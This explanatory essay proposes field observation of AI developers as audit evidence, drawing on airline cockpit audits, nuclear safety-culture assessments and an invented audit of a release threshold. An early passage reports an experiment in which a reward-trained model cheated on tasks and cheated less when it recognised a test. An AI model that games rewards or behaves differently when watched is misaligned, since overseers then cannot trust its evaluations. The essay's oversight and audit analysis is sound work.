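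A trace ethnographer would have far more material than she could read. Anthropic has the same difficulty. According to Mowshowitz, its AI monitors examine only samples of some kinds of internal use, and its researchers read about 50 of the most concerning cases a week. The company has said that by the time its models reach the doubling threshold, it plans to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI analyse them. This would help the ethnographer a great deal if the company let her use the logs. But if she relied on the company's AI to choose which ones to read, she would miss whatever it missed, so she should also pick some at random.

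Agents may not behave naturally under observation either. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue rewards, and it learned to cheat on tasks. It cheated significantly less on impossible coding problems when the researchers presented them as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the behavior being tested for. The researchers had deliberately distorted this model, and ordinary models may react less. But an observer should be careful about treating logs of formal tests as a record of how agents work the rest of the time, and should also read logs from routine jobs.

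## How field observations can serve as audit evidence

An audit tests a claim against a standard. If an AI company claims to review every dangerous model before release, an auditor compares its releases with its written rules and reports any that broke those rules. An ethnographer starts by asking what is going on, without a claim to test. She may find that two teams mean different things by "review", which the auditor ought to know before counting reviews.

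Wu describes a typical audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, which hired an outside auditor to compare its AI projects with its published ethical principles. The auditor broke each principle into testable statements, such as that the company tried to use "robust, inclusive datasets", and checked them against interviews and company documents. Wu objects that an auditor who starts from a fixed list of values may overlook whatever doesn't fit it. An auditor who arrives after the model is finished also can't easily learn which alternatives the team rejected.

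The police study of coercive control shows how field observation can help explain audit figures. An auditor could have counted how often officers used the new offence, but couldn't have explained a low number from the count alone. The researchers went out on shifts and learned that officers believed the offence required a very high standard of evidence, and that specialist units were short of resources. According to GAEN, the research contributed to the Home Office's 2021 review of the law.

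Auditors of company accounts already use observation, for example when they watch warehouse staff count stock. International Standard on Auditing 500, which covers audit evidence, lists observation alongside inspecting documents, repeating calculations and asking questions. Auditors who follow the standard must remember that they saw the procedure only once, and that people may have behaved differently because an auditor was there. Under a companion standard, they can't conclude that a control (a procedure meant to prevent or catch a problem) works just by asking staff about it.

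### Observers in the cockpit

A Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA, puts trained observers in airline cockpits on ordinary flights. Researchers at the University of Texas and Continental Airlines developed it with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, endorsed the method in 1999 and published a manual on it in 2002.

ICAO argues that airlines can learn things from LOSA that they can't learn in other ways. Accident investigators already know that a pilot's decision turned out badly, which affects how they judge it. Pilots who report incidents describe their own mistakes, and they won't report a shortcut that everyone regards as normal (ICAO uses Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance"). Surveys collect perceptions. Flight recorders show where and how often aircraft exceeded a limit, but not what the crew did beforehand.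 Pilots in a simulator follow procedures because they have no schedule to keep.

The procedure combines features from the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* with two other accounts:

1. Managers and the pilots' union sponsor the audit together, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what observers record.
2. The airline trains observers whom crews trust, usually fellow pilots.
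3. An observer joins a flight chosen at random, if the crew agrees. Aero Crew News' *Part 4* describes her as "more or less" silent.
4. She records threats to safety, the crew's errors, and how the crew handled both.
5. Her records go, without names, to a secure site that the pilots trust.
6. The airline's own experts go through every recorded threat and error at a "data verification roundtable". They check the observers' records before anyone analyses them, according to LOSA Collaborative's *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?*, a page from a firm that runs these audits.
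7. The airline picks a few targets for improvement and tells its pilots the results.

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet near a thunderstorm. The first officer dials in 6,000, and the captain notices and corrects it. The observer records the storm as a threat, the wrong altitude as an error, and the captain's correction as how the crew managed the error. The flight lands normally and nobody has a reason to report anything. LOSA observers count errors that crews catch in time, but the US Navy didn't count them on its carriers.

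By February 2002, observers had recorded more than 2,000 flights at eight airlines for Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA). In *Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012), someone who co-wrote a paper on IranAir's audit reported that many errors in the LOSA data came from inefficient training. Continental audited itself in 1996 and again in 2000, and reported 70 percent fewer approaches that failed its criteria for a stable landing. Continental had no comparison group, so its pilots may have improved for reasons other than the audits.

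The method has also spread beyond the cockpit to maintenance, air traffic control and other areas, according to the FAA. Air France Industries, a maintenance company, used accident investigations and voluntary reports to choose which jobs to watch, including engine and wheel changes. Its 26 observers completed 186 observations in two and a half months, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Choosing jobs this way makes observers more likely to see problems, but it also means the company can't use the results to estimate how often errors happen across all its work.

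An AI lab would be harder to audit this way. A flight lasts a few hours, two people do most of the work within sight of the observer, and the observer can compare what they do with the airline's detailed procedures. A release decision can take months and involve dozens of people, and no industry-wide procedure exists for making one. LOSA observers may also see crews at their best, because crews know they are being watched even though they have been promised no punishment.

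### Nuclear plants: describing before judging

Nuclear safety-culture assessments cover whole organisations, so they are closer to what an AI company would need. Safety culture means the values and habits that affect how people treat risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency's self-assessment method uses documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. Assessors first analyse each kind of evidence separately, so that a striking interview doesn't affect how they read the questionnaires.

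They then work in two stages. In the first, which resembles ethnography, they describe the culture as they found it, without grading it. In the second, which resembles an audit, they compare that description with the agency's standards, such as that leaders show a clear commitment to safety and that people learn from experience.

In an invented example, 85 percent of a plant's staff agree in a survey that they would report a problem. An auditor with only the survey would probably pass the plant, but the plant's files show that reports have fallen by half in two years. Assessors who sit in on morning meetings notice that supervisors ask "Who's going to deal with this one?" whenever a new report comes up. In interviews, technicians explain that a report means extra work for a friend. The assessors can now describe a plant where people feel free to report problems but think it inconsiderate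 to do so. Once they compare this with the standard, they have a weakness to report and some idea of how to fix it.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, made more use of such assessments after workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten about six inches into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The company investigated and blamed a focus on production at the expense of safety. In 2006 the NRC added safety culture to its oversight programme. When a plant's performance falls far enough, the NRC now expects the owner to commission an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture. NRC staff check that assessment and can do their own.

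An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, which gives the most scrutiny to plants that already look troubled. It saves money, but a plant with a poor culture may escape attention for years if it is lucky. Davis-Besse had good ratings before workers found the hole.

It is also hard to show that the assessments predict safety. A 2014 study of 63 American nuclear plants found that safety-culture survey scores were correlated with some measures of plant performance. But the study didn't use field observation, and people may give more positive answers because their plant runs smoothly.

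### Wu's ethnographic audit trails

Wu's 2024 proposal applies observation directly to AI development. An audit trail is a step-by-step record of how people built a system. Commercial aircraft makers keep audit trails, and programmers get something similar from tools such as GitHub, which record every change to a file. Meta kept a chronological log while training its OPT language model.

An ethnographic audit trail is a second record, kept by a social scientist, ethicist or anthropologist who works inside the laboratory, rather than by the developers. An auditor can learn from the software log that someone changed a threshold from 50 to 60 at 4:12 on a Tuesday. She might also learn from the ethnographer's record that the team had considered 55, that a manager had asked how many models would fail at each number, and that nobody could remember where 50 came from.

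Wu expects three benefits. Auditors would get evidence from the whole of development, including evidence for later audits. Ethnographers might notice risks that existing principles don't cover, so people could revise the principles. Ethnographers could also encourage a habit of ethical discussion by joining meetings and presenting their findings to the developers.

Advising a team conflicts with keeping an audit trail of its work. If the ethnographer persuades a team to discuss the ethics of a dataset and then records the discussion, an auditor might take it as evidence of how the team normally works. She would also be reluctant to record that her advice had turned out badly. A company that wants both benefits should probably hire two people, and let only the one who doesn't give advice keep the audit trail.

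Wu admits two obstacles. Software records every changed line, but ethnographers can't supply the context for all of them, so they need enough technical experience to guess which changes will matter. They also need access, which Wu found easier to get because he could code. He concedes that the trails would cost more than numerical measures and be harder to compare, and he recommends them mainly where AI development is new, fast-moving or high-stakes. When he proposed the trails, nobody had tested one in an actual audit.

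### An invented audit of one release

Suppose an AI company's safety framework contains this rule: "If a model solves 60 percent or more of the hacking test, the safety committee must review it before release." The company claims it followed the rule for its latest model, and an auditor has to test that claim. An observer has been inside the company for two months.

Before anyone runs the test, the auditor and the observer agree on what the framework's terms mean. They decide that "release" includes giving the model to staff for everyday work. The framework doesn't cover which score counts if the team runs the test twice, so they record this as a gap. If they waited until they knew the score, they might choose the interpretation that suited them.

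The observer plans to watch the test run, the meeting where the team first discusses the score, any committee review, and the meeting that approves the release. The auditor requests:

- the results of every run, including crashed and discarded runs, with times
- every version of the test and the threshold, with dates and the names of the people who changed them
- drafts of the slides for the release meeting
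- the committee's calendar, papers and minutes
- the release approval, and the time when anyone outside the team first got the model
- the same records for the previous twelve models

On Tuesday the model solves 63 of 100 tasks. The observer writes: "10:40. L. says 63 can't be right. Asks J. to look for broken tasks among the ones it solved. P.: 'And the ones it failed?' No answer." J. finds eight solved tasks where the answer was visible in a file. The team drops them, leaving 55 solved out of 92, or 59.8 percent. A slide for the release meeting describes the result as "below threshold". The committee never meets, and the company releases the model on Friday.

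An auditor who saw only the slide would conclude that the rule did not apply. If she also had the test logs, she would see the original score of 63 and the eight dropped tasks, and might well accept the change, since the tasks were faulty. The field note leads her to ask a better question, whether anyone checked the failures. She asks an independent engineer to examine the 37 failed tasks. He finds four that no model could have solved because a server was offline. Without them, the score is 55 out of 88, or 62.5 percent. Even if he is right about only one of the four, the score is 55 out of 91, or 60.4 percent, which is still high enough to require a review.

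The observer then fills in a coding sheet, which turns her notes into entries that someone else can check.

| What to code | Possible codes | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | Below threshold; at or above it; unknown | At or above it | Test log |
| Change to the test after the score | None; under a written rule; improvised | Improvised | Field note, file history |
| Check of solved and failed tasks | Same check; different check; not seen | Different check | Field note, file history |
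| Response to an objection | No objection; answered; unanswered | Unanswered | Field note only |
| Committee review before release | Full results; partial results; none | None | Calendar, release record |

A second person codes the same notes without seeing these entries, and the two of them record any disagreement instead of quietly settling it.

The auditor next looks for evidence that would overturn her finding. The committee's chair may have seen the full results and approved them by phone, so she asks the chair and looks for a message that confirms it. The team may also have had a written policy of checking only solved tasks, which would make the decision less improvised but no better justified. She also checks the twelve earlier models and finds that the team removed tasks after all three scores that reached the threshold but after only one of the nine that didn't. There may be an innocent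 reason, because a score that triggers a review deserves a second look. But looking for errors only among the solved tasks can only lower the score, whatever the team's motives.

She gives each part of her finding its own level of confidence:

- **No review took place before release: high confidence.** The calendar, the release record, the chair's answer and the field notes agree.
- **The rule required a review: fairly high confidence.** The first score reached the threshold, and so does the corrected score if even one of the four failed tasks was broken. The remaining doubt comes from the gap in the framework.
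- **The team meant to avoid a review: not established.** L. may honestly have thought the score was wrong.

The auditor grades the case as a significant departure from the framework. She would have called it minor if the committee had met late but seen the full results, and severe if she had shown that someone hid the first score. She recommends that any first score of 60 or more trigger the review and that the committee decide which tasks to drop.

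### What the laws and pledges require

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, could use such a finding. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety framework, and to include in that assessment any departures and the reasons for them. They also promise to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

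Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples of this include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. An observer could check both, but signatories don't have to let one in. The outside evaluators test models, and a company can do the yearly assessment itself. The invented company could honestly write "no departures" if the writers had seen only the slide.

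California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, doesn't require an outside audit, but it forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their published frameworks. Dated field notes could be important evidence in a dispute over such a statement, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep observers out.

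The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, covers more of the organisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. An auditor would have good grounds to ask to watch a control in use, since whether it works is a question about practice, but these terms don't oblige the company to agree.

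President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported that day that Trump also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other" (*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to test against. An ethnographer could use the month between the two deadlines to find out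 how staff already use the controls, so that the standards address real problems.

The companies also haven't settled who is qualified to do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so it would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may audit, but the question still needs an answer. Someone trained to inspect security certificates may never have observed a contentious meeting and taken field notes.

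In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which auditors would use secure access to non-public information to check companies' safety claims. They would examine a company's released products, its internal use of models, and how it makes safety decisions. Field observation would fit best in the examination of safety decisions, where documents are the weakest evidence. The proposal has four assurance levels, with higher levels allowing readers more confidence in an audit. METR and Apollo already have some of the access that such audits would need, though under agreements they negotiated with the companies.

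### Can an auditor rely on field notes?

Two observers at the same meeting may disagree about whether a silence meant consent. A LOSA roundtable can catch an observer's misunderstanding of a procedure, but it can't catch a misheard pilot. An audit team can measure part of the problem by having two people code the same meetings. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 entries, and each codes "no objection" 85 percent of the time. They would agree on 74.5 percent of entries by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (90 − 74.5) ÷ (100 − 74.5), or about 0.61. Most researchers would call that acceptable but not impressive. The auditor should publish the figure and shouldn't base a serious finding on a single observer's impression.

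Fieldwork is also slow and expensive. Air France's 26 observers completed about seven observations each in two and a half months. An AI company may release another model in that time, and a finding about the earlier model's score could then be out of date. But a finding about how a team works, such as that it checks only the tasks its models solve, will probably still apply to the next model. The observer can also send the auditor short interim reports instead of saving everything for a book, as Latour did.

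AI companies are harder to compare than airlines, because pilots everywhere do much the same job, while each AI company sets its own frameworks and thresholds. Auditors could agree to code the same few items at every company, such as whether a required review took place and whether anyone answered an objection. They shouldn't rank companies by the number of objections, though, because a company with forty may have a healthier culture than one with none.

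A shared coding sheet can easily become a checklist. Once managers know that observers record objections, they may end every meeting by asking for concerns without waiting for an answer. The entry will look good even though nothing has changed, which is the decoupling that Ali and colleagues found in ethics teams. Observers can reduce this risk by writing full notes before they code anything, and by revising an item on the sheet when the notes show that it has become a ritual. Each revision makes the results harder to compare with earlier years, so auditors can't fully prevent ritual answers and also keep the results comparable.

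Observation may also silence the people an auditor most needs to hear. A LOSA addresses this by guaranteeing that nobody will be punished for what an observer sees. The FAA's guidance circular *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) doesn't require an airline to share the results with the regulator. This probably helps pilots behave naturally, but it prevents a LOSA from holding an airline to account. An auditor who reports to the public can protect individual employees from punishment but can't promise their company that her findings will have no consequences.

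In the invented audit, P. took a risk by asking about the failed tasks. If the auditor quotes the question, everyone in the room will know that P. asked it. The auditor can avoid this by using the note only as a lead and publishing the engineer's check of the 37 tasks, which she could have ordered without any tip. The unanswered objection is harder to report because the field note is the only evidence of it. She could combine it with others and report, for example, that staff raised eleven objections in twenty meetings and got answers to four. Colleagues would find it much harder to work out who had spoken, but P. might still decide to keep quiet at the next meeting.
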